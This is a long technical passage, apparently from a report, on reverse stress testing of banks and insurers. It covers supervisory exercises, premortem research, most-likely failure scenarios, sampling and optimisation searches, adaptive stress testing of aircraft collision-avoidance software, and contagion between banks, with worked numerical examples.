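Two banks illustrate the difference between the two failure points. The example bank has 65 billion of CET1 capital and 500 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 13%. A hypothetical weaker bank has the same risk-weighted assets but only 35 billion of capital, so its ratio is 7%. The comparison uses a minimum ratio of 4.5%, as in the Federal Reserve's test, and assumes that risk-weighted assets don't change.

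| | Example bank | Weaker bank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting CET1 ratio | 13% | 7% |
| Loss that lowers the ratio by 300 basis points | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| Ratio after that loss | 10% | 4% |
| Loss that lowers the ratio to 4.5% | 42.5 billion | 12.5 billion |

With the ECB's target, both banks look for events that would cause a loss of 15 billion. That loss would put the weaker bank below the minimum but leave the example bank with more than twice what it needs. With New Zealand's target, each bank looks for events that would put it in breach, which is closer to failure in the ordinary sense. The disadvantage is that a strong bank has to imagine something extraordinary. Property prices alone would have to fall by more than ten standard deviations to cause the loss of 42.5 billion.

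The ECB's test looks for serious damage rather than failure, since a bank can survive a fall of three percentage points in its capital ratio. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand described its target as the point where banks "effectively fail". That is closer to actual failure, but Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank both collapsed without first breaching their minimum capital requirements. Neither target measures the loss of confidence that the British rule treats as failure.

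The Reserve Bank of New Zealand is now running a similar test on eight life and health insurers. Its *2026 Banking and Insurance Stress Tests* (2026) defines failure as a breach of the minimum solvency margin, the least capital an insurer may hold above its liabilities. The findings are due in the last quarter of 2026.

### Whether reverse tests find what forward tests miss

No published study seems to compare the dangers that reverse and forward stress tests found at the same banks. The ECB warns against comparing its 2026 results with those of the regular EU-wide forward tests, because the methods and aims are too different. In its 2018 review of supervisory practice, the EBA found that many banks made poor use of stress tests, but it did not measure whether reverse tests found more than forward ones.

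The closest thing to a comparison between reverse and forward tests comes from New Zealand. According to Good Returns, the Reserve Bank said that the damage to capital was generally greater in the reverse test than in its forward tests, apart from a very severe Covid-19 scenario in 2020. But the banks had to make their scenarios harsh enough to breach the capital minimum, so large losses were certain from the start and are not evidence that the reverse test was better at finding danger.

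The causes the banks identified were only partly new. Unemployment and property prices drove most of the loan losses, and both are standard in forward tests, including the Federal Reserve's. The new elements were mostly the events that set off a familiar kind of recession. Some of the more unusual threats were already familiar to the Reserve Bank, whose programme since 2020 has also covered climate risks, cyberattacks and natural disasters (Nicholls, Adams-Kane and Yankanna, 2026, *Reserve Bank’s Three-year Stress Test Plan 2026 to 2028*).

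Hawkesby said in November 2024 that the reverse test's results were shaping the design of later tests, and the 2025 forward test was about geopolitical risk. *Assessing banks' resilience to geopolitical risks* (Nicholls, Adams-Kane and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the large banks were well placed to withstand it. The two results don't conflict, because in 2024 the banks increased the severity until they failed, whereas in 2025 the supervisor fixed the scenario in advance. A reverse test may be most useful as a source of ideas for forward tests that every bank then has to take.

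The tests made banks describe in detail how they might fail, but it is unknown whether those descriptions were accurate. Neither central bank followed up to see whether its banks' scenarios came true or their remedies worked. The Gulf conflict did not properly test the European results either, because nobody has published a comparison of each bank's predicted and actual losses.

### Experiments on imagining failure

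Psychologists have tested a simpler question, whether people think of more causes when they imagine that an event has already happened. The best-known result comes from experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. In his article on the premortem, Klein wrote that the researchers had found a 30% increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes.

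According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the experiments measured how many reasons people gave, not the quality of those reasons. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might occur. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 has produced 30% more, but the extra three could all be wrong. The often repeated figure therefore supports only the claim that treating an event as certain helps people produce more reasons.

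Later experiments are more relevant to banks. Collins describes a study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or brainstorming. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. These teams were also better at spotting dangers missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

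This study is the best evidence that starting from failure improves answers, because the judges could compare the teams' answers with what had gone wrong. But it involved only about 20 teams and a single engineering plan, and it compared starting from failure with brainstorming, which is much less structured than a forward stress test.

Imagining failure also affects confidence. Collins reports that Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. This rise is reasonable if the solutions are good, but the ECB's results give some reason to worry about banks, which also found remedies for their imagined failures and were sometimes too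 optimistic about them.

The technique may also make people look for causes in the wrong place. The studies summarised in *Problems with Premortems* (2021) found that it reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. Similarly, New Zealand's banks mostly chose wars, disasters and diseases as triggers, none of which their managers could have caused. This may be only because the supervisor wanted plausible scenarios, and war is a real threat. But Northern Rock chose to depend on market funding, and Silicon Valley Bank chose to buy long-dated bonds with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. A bank that starts its search with an outside event could easily overlook such a decision.

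## Choosing the most plausible of the scenarios that cause failure

A bank with a statistical model of its risk factors can calculate the most likely failure scenario, which is the one in the failure set with the highest probability density.

### Deriving the scenario

The calculation is simplest when the risk factors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the loss is a weighted sum of them. Write x for the scenario, w for the loss per unit of each risk factor and k for the loss that counts as failure. For the example bank, x = (u, p), w = (3, 4) and k = 15. The loss is w'x, which is shorthand for 3u + 4p. A table of numbers S, the covariance matrix, describes how much each risk factor varies and how closely they move together. If the average change in each factor is zero, the density of a scenario is proportional to

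exp(−½ x'S⁻¹x)

The density falls as x'S⁻¹x rises, so the most likely failing scenario is the one that minimizes x'S⁻¹x. This scenario must lie exactly on the failure line, because if a scenario costs the bank 16 billion, shrinking every change in it slightly gives a more likely scenario that still ruins the bank.

On a graph, scenarios of equal density form ellipses around the origin. The smallest ellipse that reaches the failure line touches it at a single point, which is the answer. The ellipse and the line run in the same direction there, so S⁻¹x = λw for some number λ, and therefore x = λSw. The loss must equal k, which means that λ = k/(w'Sw). The most likely failure scenario is

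x* = kSw/(w'Sw)

Here w'Sw is the variance of the loss, and Sw lists each risk factor's covariance with the loss. Each risk factor therefore moves by the amount one would predict knowing only that the bank had lost k.

The square root of x'S⁻¹x is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a scenario is from normal conditions in standard deviations, after allowing for correlation. If unemployment usually rises when property prices fall, a scenario in which both happen is closer to normal than one in which only one does. The most likely failure scenario is at distance

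k/√(w'Sw)

This is the failure threshold divided by the standard deviation of the loss. Hurlin and colleagues call x* the "design point", the term structural engineers use for the most probable point of failure.

### The example bank's most likely failure

Suppose first that unemployment and property prices are uncorrelated. Then Sw is (3, 4) and w'Sw is 9 + 16 = 25. The most likely failure scenario is 15 × (3, 4)/25 = (1.8, 2.4), at a distance of 15/5 = 3. The bank fails whenever its loss is at least three standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 0.00135. If the model describes changes over a year, that is about one year in 740.

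Now suppose the correlation between a rise in unemployment and a fall in property prices is 0.5. Then Sw = (3 + 2, 1.5 + 4) = (5, 5.5) and w'Sw = 15 + 22 = 37. The most likely failure scenario becomes 15 × (5, 5.5)/37, or about (2.03, 2.23). Its distance is 15/√37, or about 2.47, and the probability of failure is about 0.0068, or roughly one year in 150.

| Scenario (u, p) | Distance if uncorrelated | Distance if correlation is 0.5 |
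|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5.77 |
| (0, 3.75) | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| (2.03, 2.23) | 3.01 | 2.47 |

The correlation barely changes the scenario but makes failure five times as likely. A risk manager could use either version of the scenario to plan management actions, but needs a good estimate of the correlation to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The table also shows that a crash in one market alone becomes less plausible when the two move together, so the bank shouldn't count on one business staying healthy while the other suffers.

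The distance is easy to misread as a probability. Hurlin and colleagues convert it into a plausibility score, which is the probability of a joint shock at least that far from normal, in any direction. For two risk factors and a distance of 3, the score is about 1.1%. This is eight times the bank's probability of failure, because the score also counts booms and other shocks that the bank would survive. With eight risk factors, the score for the same distance is about 34%. Hurlin and colleagues recommend using the score to compare portfolios and models, but the comparison works only if they have the same number of risk factors. Adding six irrelevant variables to the two-factor model would make the failure scenario look much more plausible without changing the bank's chance of failing.

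### Skewed risk factors

The normal distribution is symmetric, but many financial variables are skewed, with a longer tail of extreme values on one side. In *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, McNeil and Smith (2012) replaced density with a measure called half-space depth. With two factors, a scenario's depth is the smallest probability of landing on one side of a straight line through it, considering lines at every angle. Depth falls from close to 0.5 near the middle of the distribution to close to zero for extreme scenarios.

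The most plausible failure is then the failing scenario with the greatest depth. For the example bank with uncorrelated factors, this scenario is again (1.8, 2.4), and its depth of 0.00135 equals the bank's probability of failure. Density and depth rank scenarios in the same order for normal distributions and for others with elliptical contours.

The two rankings can differ when the risk factors are skewed. According to Giorgi and McNeil (2014), in *On the Computation of Multivariate Scenario Sets*, a scenario set based on density tends to shift towards the shorter tail and leave out too many extreme scenarios in the longer one. They fitted a skewed distribution to one-year changes in three-year and ten-year government bond yields and drew the contour of scenarios with a depth of 0.005, or one in 200. The contour was very close to an ellipse even though the distribution was skewed, which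 makes such sets much easier to calculate.

Depth also has a flaw. It can make a loss look less plausible than it is, because every scenario that reaches the loss can have a depth smaller than the loss's probability. Giorgi and McNeil cite an example by McNeil and Smith with two independent, exponentially distributed risk factors. For some portfolios in this example, a loss with a 28% probability comes only from scenarios with a depth below 28%. Reverse stress tests deal with far more extreme losses, so the example is more a reason to interpret depth carefully than a reason to reject the method.

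### Estimating the scenario from past losses

The methods so far require a formula for the distribution of the risk factors. Glasserman, Kang and Kang, in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, avoid choosing one in advance. They average the risk factors over the past observations in which the loss exceeded the threshold, then multiply the average by a coefficient that depends on how heavy the tails are.

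The example bank shows why the coefficient is necessary. With uncorrelated normal factors, the average of its failing scenarios is about (1.97, 2.63), which lies beyond the failure line because some of those scenarios cost the bank more than 15 billion. The most likely failing scenario is (1.8, 2.4), about 91% of the average. Heavier tails make extreme losses more common, which moves the average further out, so the coefficient must be smaller.

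Empirical likelihood measures the uncertainty in the average. The analyst gives each past observation a weight and checks how uneven the weights must be for the weighted average to equal a candidate scenario. If nearly all the weight must go on a few observations, the candidate is implausible. The method is limited by having few extreme losses to average. Zhou and Nolde tested it on 500 simulated samples of 3,000 observations each, setting the threshold so that only about 30 observations in each sample would exceed it. The typical error was 7.6% for one risk factor and 13.4% for the other, even though the simulation met all the method's assumptions.

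Their own method, based on vine copulas, had errors of about 1.7% and 4.5% in its two best versions. A copula describes how variables move together, separately from how much each one varies. A vine copula builds this description from pairs of variables, so it can represent two currencies that tend to crash together and another pair that doesn't. The method drops the assumption of elliptical contours. It estimates the joint distribution of exchange rates and losses from past data, then finds the most likely failure scenario.

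In a second simulation, modelled on a bank's portfolio of four currencies, the vine methods estimated the pound's movement with a typical error of about 10%, compared with 39% for the method of Glasserman and colleagues. This comparison is less fair because Zhou and Nolde generated the data from a vine copula.

A small error can still matter because the estimated scenario may not quite cause failure. In the first simulation, the two most accurate vine estimates reached the loss threshold in fewer than half of the samples and fell just short in the rest. A cruder version that overshot by about 2% reached the threshold in 95% of samples. A bank can calculate the loss in its chosen scenario and make the scenario slightly harsher if the loss falls short of the threshold.

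### Losses larger than any on record

A bank that has never come close to failing has no failures in its data to average. Deo's method in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) does not require data containing losses as severe as the one under study. It uses large deviations theory, which studies how very rare events happen. When such an event happens, it usually happens in the most likely way it could, so extreme losses cluster around a few combinations of risk factors.

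Deo's method stretches historical observations until some of them cause the required loss. It multiplies the largest risk factor in each observation by a chosen number and the others by less. If the number is 2, an observation of (3, 1) becomes (6, 1.41). The analyst then keeps the stretched observations whose loss exceeds the threshold. Deo proves that, under his assumptions, the stretching makes large losses more frequent without changing which combinations of risk factors are most likely to cause them.

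Deo tested the method on a simulated network of 30 insurers exposed to ten sources of loss, with a threshold that losses exceed once in 1,000 times. In 100,000 draws, the true model would produce about 100 losses above the threshold. A common alternative to his method, the Gaussian copula, produced none, even though he had given it the correct distribution for each source. His method closely reproduced the distribution of extreme losses from samples of no more than 1,000 observations.

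The difference is striking, but the test used artificial data that satisfied the theory's assumptions, including fairly light tails. Stretching past observations also can't reveal a cause of loss that never appeared in them. For example, stretching a bank's records won't produce a run if they cover only years in which its lenders stayed calm.

### Stressing the whole distribution

A single scenario gives one value for each risk factor. Another approach changes the probabilities of all scenarios at once and looks for the smallest change that worsens the bank's prospects to a set threshold. It measures the change by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, which is zero if nothing changes. Thomas Breuer and Imre Csiszár, among others, have applied this measure to stress tests.

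Suppose the example bank's risk factors are uncorrelated, and it wants the smallest change in their distribution that raises its expected loss from zero to 15 billion. The solution moves the average from (0, 0) to (1.8, 2.4) and leaves the spread and correlation unchanged. The relative entropy is 4.5, half the square of the Mahalanobis distance. The new average is the most likely failure scenario, and the bank loses more than 15 billion in half of the scenarios around it.

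The result depends on how the bank defines the stress. If it wants the smallest change in scenario probabilities that raises its probability of failure to 5%, it must multiply the probability of every failing scenario by 37 and reduce that of every surviving scenario by about 5%. The failing scenarios keep the same relative likelihoods, so this definition doesn't single out one of them.

*Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2023) extends the approach to losses that build up over time. It starts with a standard model of insurance claims, in which claims arrive at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed distribution. It then imposes a stress on the total loss at the end of the period and finds the smallest change to the model that produces that stress. In the stressed model, the arrival rate and the sizes of claims depend on the date and on the losses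 so far. Unlike a single scenario, this shows an insurer how a bad year might develop and when it could still intervene.

### Heavy tails

Real markets often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, meaning that extreme events are more likely. A standard alternative is Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. Suppose unemployment and property prices follow a joint t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the same standard deviations as before and no correlation. The density still depends only on the Mahalanobis distance, so the most likely failure scenario is still (1.8, 2.4). However, the probability of failure rises from 0.00135 to about 0.0066. A bank that reported only the scenario would not show that failure had become about five times as likely.

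In this joint distribution, extreme movements in the two variables tend to coincide even though their correlation is zero. If the two variables instead follow independent t distributions, the most likely failure scenario moves to about (0.4, 3.45), a property crash with hardly any rise in unemployment. Its density is about twice that of (1.8, 2.4). When heavy-tailed shocks are independent, a large loss is more likely to come from one enormous shock than from two moderately large ones.

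Both models have the same standard deviations and correlation as the original normal model, so a bank that estimates only those quantities can't tell whether to prepare for a broad recession or a property crash. It would need data on how often extreme movements occur together, which is the kind of data it has least of.

### Correlations that change in a crisis

Correlations often strengthen in a crisis. If unemployment and property prices are uncorrelated in ordinary years but have a correlation of 0.9 in a crisis, the example bank's probability of failure in a crisis is about 0.014, ten times the figure it would calculate using data from ordinary years.

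Correlations can also change direction. Sparviero and Viola simulated an 11% fall in European government bonds over 58 trading days, a shock they modelled on August to October 2022. In the median simulation, European shares rose by 12% and American shares by 11%. They explain that these gains fit the historical relationship between bonds and shares in their sample. But in 2022, rising interest rates reduced the value of both. A bank that relied on the simulation would have wrongly expected gains on its shares to offset its losses on bonds.

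Their remedy is to estimate correlations from periods that resemble the stress, but such periods are scarce. When they resampled only the past observations closest to the stress scenario, the simulations kept drawing the same few days and so varied too little. An analyst therefore has to choose between relying on those few observations and adding more data from conditions less like the stress. Running the calculation under several correlations, as in the table for the example bank, at least shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

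### A second route to failure

A failure set can have more than one peak in probability density. Suppose the example bank, with uncorrelated normal risk factors, has also sold options that would ruin it if property prices rose by 3.1 standard deviations. The bank can now fail in a slump, most likely at (1.8, 2.4), or in a property boom, most likely at (0, −3.1). The calculation returns only the slump scenario because it is slightly closer to normal conditions, but the boom accounts for about 42% of the bank's total probability of failure.

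Knowing only about the slump could even make the bank less safe. Its managers might try to protect it from the slump by betting that property prices will fall, but this bet would lose money in the boom and make failure in the boom more likely.

Zhou and Nolde found a real case of this in a portfolio of five currencies. Its large losses usually occurred when the recorded value of the Canadian dollar rose, but from December 2015 to February 2016, and again from March 2020, they tended to occur when it fell. With all the data combined, the vine method returned a scenario close to the more common pattern and did not reveal the other. The method of Glasserman and colleagues averaged the two patterns, producing a scenario in which the estimated loss fell short of the threshold. Zhou and Nolde solved this by splitting the data into two groups and estimating a scenario for each.

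Hurlin and colleagues propose reporting a region instead of a point. The region contains every failing scenario whose squared distance is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. For the example bank, the minimum is 9. With a tolerance of 1, the region includes every failing scenario with at least 61% of the density of the most plausible one. Along the slump's failure line, the region runs from (1, 3) to (2.6, 1.8). The rise in unemployment could therefore be anything from 1 to 2.6 standard deviations, so the single answer of 1.8 is much less precise than it looks. The region also includes the property boom, whose squared distance is 9.61. A tolerance of 0.5 would exclude the boom, so the bank needs to try more than one tolerance.

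Because a region contains infinitely many scenarios, they also suggest a way to reduce it to a list of typically five to 12. The method starts with the most likely failure scenario and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already on the list. For the example bank, the next entry would come from the boom, but only if the search algorithm has explored the failure set thoroughly enough to include the boom among the candidates. Their framework also lets a bank fix the severity of a geopolitical crisis at several levels and find, for each level, the most likely economic conditions that would combine with the crisis to cause failure.

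A varied list still doesn't show how much each route contributes to the risk. Another danger might be a double shock, in which a bank fails only if unemployment rises and property prices fall by at least 2.2 standard deviations each. Its most likely scenario is about as far from normal as the boom's, at a distance of 3.11 compared with 3.10. But the double shock has a probability of only about 0.00019, compared with about 0.00097 for the boom, because it requires two conditions to hold at once. A board deciding which danger to deal with first therefore needs the probability of each route as well as its most likely scenario.

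### Causes outside the model

All these methods search only among the variables in the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a cyberattack costs the example bank 15 billion. The bank's annual probability of failure is then about 1.1%, more than eight times the original figure. A model with only unemployment and property prices would still return (1.8, 2.4) and a failure rate of one year in 740. A model of mortgage defaults and house prices would likewise have missed Northern Rock's reliance on funding markets.

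Adding the missing cause as a variable helps if someone has thought of it and can measure it. Hurlin and colleagues do this for geopolitical risk with an index based on how often major newspapers report on wars, terrorism and international tension. The index lets them estimate how geopolitical trouble and the economy move together, but it reduces every kind of trouble to one number. A war in the Gulf and a conflict over Taiwan could produce the same value but bankrupt quite different borrowers.

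Some causes have no stable probability. For example, the chance that hackers will attack a bank on its weakest day depends partly on whether they know which day that is.

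## Searching for failure by simulation and optimisation

The formula for the most likely failure scenario works because the example bank's loss is a weighted sum. Real losses rarely are. For example, a bank that runs short of capital lends less, which weakens the economy. More borrowers then default, using up more of the bank's capital. A simulator, a program that calculates such effects step by step, can follow this chain from a scenario to its outcome. Analysts usually can't turn the simulator into a formula that works backward from a failure to its causes, so they have to run it many times and look for failures.

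### The cost of random sampling

The simplest search draws scenarios at random and counts the failures. If a fraction p of scenarios cause failure and the analyst makes n runs, the estimate of p has a typical relative error of

√((1 − p)/(np))

When failures are rare, the relative standard error of a failure rate estimated by random simulation is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, the analyst needs about 100 million runs, which would take more than three years on a single computer at one second each. Even a 95% chance of seeing one failure takes about 3 million runs. The example bank fails far more often, about once in 740 runs, so about 74,000 runs would be enough for a 10% error.

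### Mining simulations of the euro area

Random sampling is practical when failure is not too rare. For *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (2024), Aikman, Angotti and Budnik simulated thousands of possible futures for the euro area with a model of its 19 economies and about 90 of its banks. Each run covers the five years from the end of 2022 and combines economic shocks resampled from the past with random variations in the model's uncertain coefficients. They then sorted the runs by outcome and kept the bad ones. Analysts can change the failure point without rerunning the model, so one set of simulations can serve many reverse stress tests.

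One of their failure points was a CET1 ratio below 10% for all the banks combined:

| Horizon | Median CET1 ratio | Ratio that 1% of runs fall below | Share of runs below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.2% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 years | 14.2% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 5 years | 13.8% | −3.2% | 9% |

The causes of failure depended on the time horizon. Within a year, the greatest danger was a burst of inflation that raised interest rates and lowered bond and share prices. Over three years it was an ordinary recession, and over five years a longer one.

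The one-year result is fragile because 0.2% of 5,000 runs is only ten, and Aikman and colleagues consider these scenarios too improbable to interpret with much confidence. They also applied a looser rule, keeping the worst 10% of runs. At three years, the ratio was above 10% in more than two-thirds of those runs, so most of them represent bad times rather than failure.

The simulations also show why an analyst can't simply scale up a mild recession. A somewhat weaker economy barely affected the banks' capital ratio while they had plenty of capital, but once capital was low, even a slightly weaker economy did much more damage. In the model, a bank short of capital cuts its lending by more than a bank with an equally large surplus expands it, and investors charge weak banks more for funding.

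A supervisor may care about lending as well as capital. In *Enhancing Financial Stability* (2024), a summary of the work, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik compare the worst scenarios for capital alone with the worst for capital and lending together. Both sets of scenarios are recessions, but capital is more sensitive to falling asset prices and lending to inflation-adjusted interest rates.

### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

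In importance sampling, the analyst draws scenarios from a distribution centred near the failure set, so that failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each run by its original probability density divided by its new one. For the example bank with uncorrelated normal risk factors, a sensible centre is the most likely failure scenario, (1.8, 2.4). About half the runs then fail. A run at the centre counts as 0.011 of a failure, because its density is 90 times as high under the new distribution as under the original.

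The weighted share of failures estimates the bank's true failure rate. About 340 runs are enough for an error of 10%, compared with 74,000 for random sampling. If the failure were a one-in-a-million event with the same straight boundary, about 540 runs would be enough, compared with 100 million for random sampling.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if there is a second route to failure, such as the options that would ruin the bank in a property boom. Draws centred on the slump reach the boom about once in 50 million runs. A sample of 340 would almost certainly miss it and give a failure rate of about 0.00135 instead of the true 0.0023, with no sign of the error in the results. Drawing from several centres, including ordinary conditions, reduces this risk.

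Often nobody knows where to put the centre. The cross-entropy method finds one in rounds:

1. Draw scenarios from the ordinary distribution and keep the worst 10%. For the example bank, these are the runs that lose more than about 6.4 billion.
2. Move the centre to the average of the scenarios kept, which is about (1.05, 1.40).
3. Draw again from the new distribution. Slightly more than 10% of runs now lose at least 15 billion, so the search has reached the failure point.
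4. Average the failing runs, weighted as in importance sampling. This gives a centre of about (1.97, 2.63), which the analyst uses for the final estimate.

Each round needs only moderately rare events, so the search can reach a very rare failure in stages. But it moves towards whichever failures it finds first, so it can miss the boom, as sampling around a badly chosen centre can.

### Optimising for the nearest failure

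An analyst who wants a scenario rather than a probability can use an optimiser. This program repeatedly adjusts an initial guess, looking for the scenario closest to normal conditions that still causes the failure. Hurlin and colleagues designed their framework for company loans in a geopolitical crisis around such a search.

A scenario in the framework consists of a level of geopolitical risk, g, and a list of economic changes, x. The probability that a company defaults follows from

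log odds of default = normal log odds + βx + δg

The sensitivities β and δ differ between sectors, so a crisis can hurt an exporter more than a local retailer. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of default and δ is 0.5. If g rises to 2 and the economy doesn't change, the odds of default rise by a factor of about 2.7 and the probability becomes 5.3%.

The framework converts these probabilities into a portfolio loss by taking a high percentile of possible losses, which is well above zero even in normal conditions. Suppose the example bank has 500 billion of loans, each with a 2% chance of default and a loss of 40% after default, and a correlation of 0.2 between borrowers. At the 99.9th percentile, which international capital rules use, the loss is about 45 billion before any crisis begins. The bank's failure point is a loss of 15 billion, so the optimiser would return almost normal conditions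 as the most likely failure scenario. Counting only the increase in loss caused by the scenario would avoid this.

An optimiser can also stop at the wrong answer. If it starts in a property boom, it may settle on (0, −3.1), because every small step from there leads either to survival or to a less likely failure. It would then miss the slump, which is slightly closer to normal. Hurlin and colleagues recommend starting the search from many points and keeping the failure closest to normal.

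The framework also restricts the inputs. Geopolitical risk must rise, and the analyst can require that no borrower becomes safer. These limits exclude strange scenarios, but the second would probably also exclude the property boom, since borrowers tend to default less in a boom. The paper sets out the method without applying it to a real bank, so it is unknown how well the search works in practice.

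### Describing failures with simple ranges

A large search may produce thousands of failing runs, too many for a board to read. Scenario discovery, which researchers at the American policy institute RAND developed for long-term planning, summarises these runs as ranges of inputs. A common algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs.

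Two numbers describe the resulting box. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of runs inside it that fail. For the example bank without the options, two possible boxes are:

| Rise in unemployment (standard deviations) | Fall in property prices (standard deviations) | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | At least 2 | 56% | 49% |
| At least 2.2 | At least 2.1 | 18% | 100% |

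The wider box captures more than half of the failures but also includes many scenarios the bank survives. The bank fails in every scenario in the narrower box, but that box leaves out most of the ways it can fail. Neither box includes a property crash with steady unemployment, so the analyst would remove the failures already captured and look for another box.

Analysts often use scenario discovery when they can't assign probabilities to the inputs. They spread their runs evenly over the possible values, so the density measures how reliably a combination of inputs causes failure but not how likely that combination is to occur.

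### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on the order of events. Two aircraft may collide only if one pilot reacts late and the other then turns the wrong way. With several possible events at each moment, the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the flight.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game against the system they are testing. The player is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft's manoeuvre. Its rewards are:

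| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The simulation continues after a disturbance | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |
| The simulation ends in failure | A fixed bonus |
| The simulation ends without failure | Minus the distance by which it missed failure |

The penalty for a miss guides the learner towards failure before it has found one. The logarithms make it prefer likely failures, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities themselves. Suppose one near-collision takes five disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, while another takes one with a probability of one in a million and four of 0.5. Their logarithms add up to about −11.5 and −16.6, so the learner prefers the first. Without this preference, the search would find many useless failures. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane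 too late for you to avoid it.

The bonus has to be large enough that failures score higher than harmless flights. If it were zero and the simulator measured distance in kilometres, an uneventful flight with five disturbances of probability 0.5 and a miss of 5 kilometres would score about −8.5. This is higher than the score of either near-collision, so the learner would be steered towards the harmless flight.

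The team applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. They had the software only as a compiled program and couldn't inspect its internal state, so the learner chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined the disturbances. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the failure exactly. The learner used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and runs more simulations on promising branches while still exploring those it has rarely tried.

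Researchers tested the collision avoidance system ACAS X in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace and rewarded the learner for finding encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This helps in deciding whether to replace the old system, because a new one can be safer on average and still introduce new dangers.

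Later work changed both the learner and the system under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found failures more efficiently than tree search, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), one failure was a predicted arc that ran about three nautical miles past its correct endpoint.

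### Losses that spread between banks

A bank's losses can also depend on what other banks do. The plans in the ECB's exercise might lead many banks to sell the same assets at once. The price would then fall, and every bank that still held those assets would lose money.

Suppose ten copies of the example bank own the same bonds. Each sells some of them once it has lost more than 10 billion, and each sale costs all ten banks another 0.4 billion. A recession costs each bank 12 billion. A test of one bank alone counts only that bank's sale, so the bank loses 12.4 billion and survives. In the recession itself, all ten banks sell, so each loses 16 billion and fails.

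A bank tested alone reaches its failure point after an initial loss of 14.6 billion, but 11 billion is enough when all ten banks are selling. With uncorrelated normal risk factors, the lower threshold makes failure about eight times as likely, roughly one year in 72 instead of one in 570. Reverse stress testing each bank alone would therefore produce a scenario that is too extreme and a probability that is too low.

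Baes and Schaanning searched for dangerous scenarios of this kind in *Reverse stress testing: Scenario design for macroprudential stress tests* (2023), using data from the 2016 EU-wide stress test. Their algorithm looks for shocks that cause the largest losses through forced sales, even if each bank responds as well as it can. They sorted 10,000 such scenarios into 12 families and found that very different scenarios tended to hurt the same banks. If this holds generally, a supervisor could identify the most vulnerable banks without knowing which crisis is coming.

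Testing the whole system can miss a danger to a single bank. Aikman and colleagues compared each bank's capital in its own worst scenarios with its capital in the system's worst scenarios. Banks generally did worse in their own, and the widest gaps were mostly at small banks with unusual businesses. Supervisors therefore need to test individual banks as well as the whole system.

### When a search finds no failure

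If 1,000 random runs all end in survival, the analyst can be 95% confident that the simulator's failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is roughly three divided by the number of runs. This is a weak guarantee for rare failures. The example bank's failure rate is 0.135%, so 1,000 runs would contain no failures about a quarter of the time.

This rule doesn't apply to an optimiser or a reinforcement learner, because their runs are not random draws. If they find no failure, there may be none, or they may have kept searching the wrong area. Lee and colleagues note that such searches generally can't prove that a system has no failures. Formal verification can sometimes prove mathematically that a model of the system never reaches a failure, but it struggles with large systems, and engineers often have to simplify the model first. A more modest check is to plant a known failure in the simulator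 and see whether the search finds it.

The result also depends on how much of the input space the search covers and on the limits set for the inputs. Ten possible values for each of the Federal Reserve's eight variables make 100 million combinations, so a million runs could cover at most 1% of them. If an analyst lets unemployment rise and property prices fall by no more than two standard deviations each, the example bank can lose at most 14 billion, and no search within those limits will find a failure.

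Wider limits and more runs can't reveal a cause that the simulator leaves out. A generative model might produce stranger inputs, but the simulator still has to represent their effects. In the euro-area model, for instance, banks can borrow as much as they need from financial markets, though weak banks pay more, so no number of runs would produce a bank that, like Northern Rock, can't borrow at all.

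## Searching for failure with generative models

A generative model learns the joint pattern in past data and produces new examples that follow it. Image generators do this with pictures, and financial models with interest rates, share prices and unemployment. Most of the methods described so far need an analyst to choose a formula for the distribution of the risk factors or to resample past observations. A generative model estimates the distribution from the data, including awkward features such as two markets that crash together but otherwise move independently.

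For a reverse stress test, the analyst can sample from the generator at random and keep the scenarios that cause failure. If a generator had learned the example bank's risk factors perfectly, 100,000 scenarios would include about 135 failures. The analyst can also condition the model on the loss, by training it with each observation's loss as an extra input, and then request scenarios for a loss of 15 billion. *Extrapolation and generative algorithms for three applications in finance* (2024) treats a reverse stress test as a mapping of this kind, from the value of a portfolio back to market conditions.

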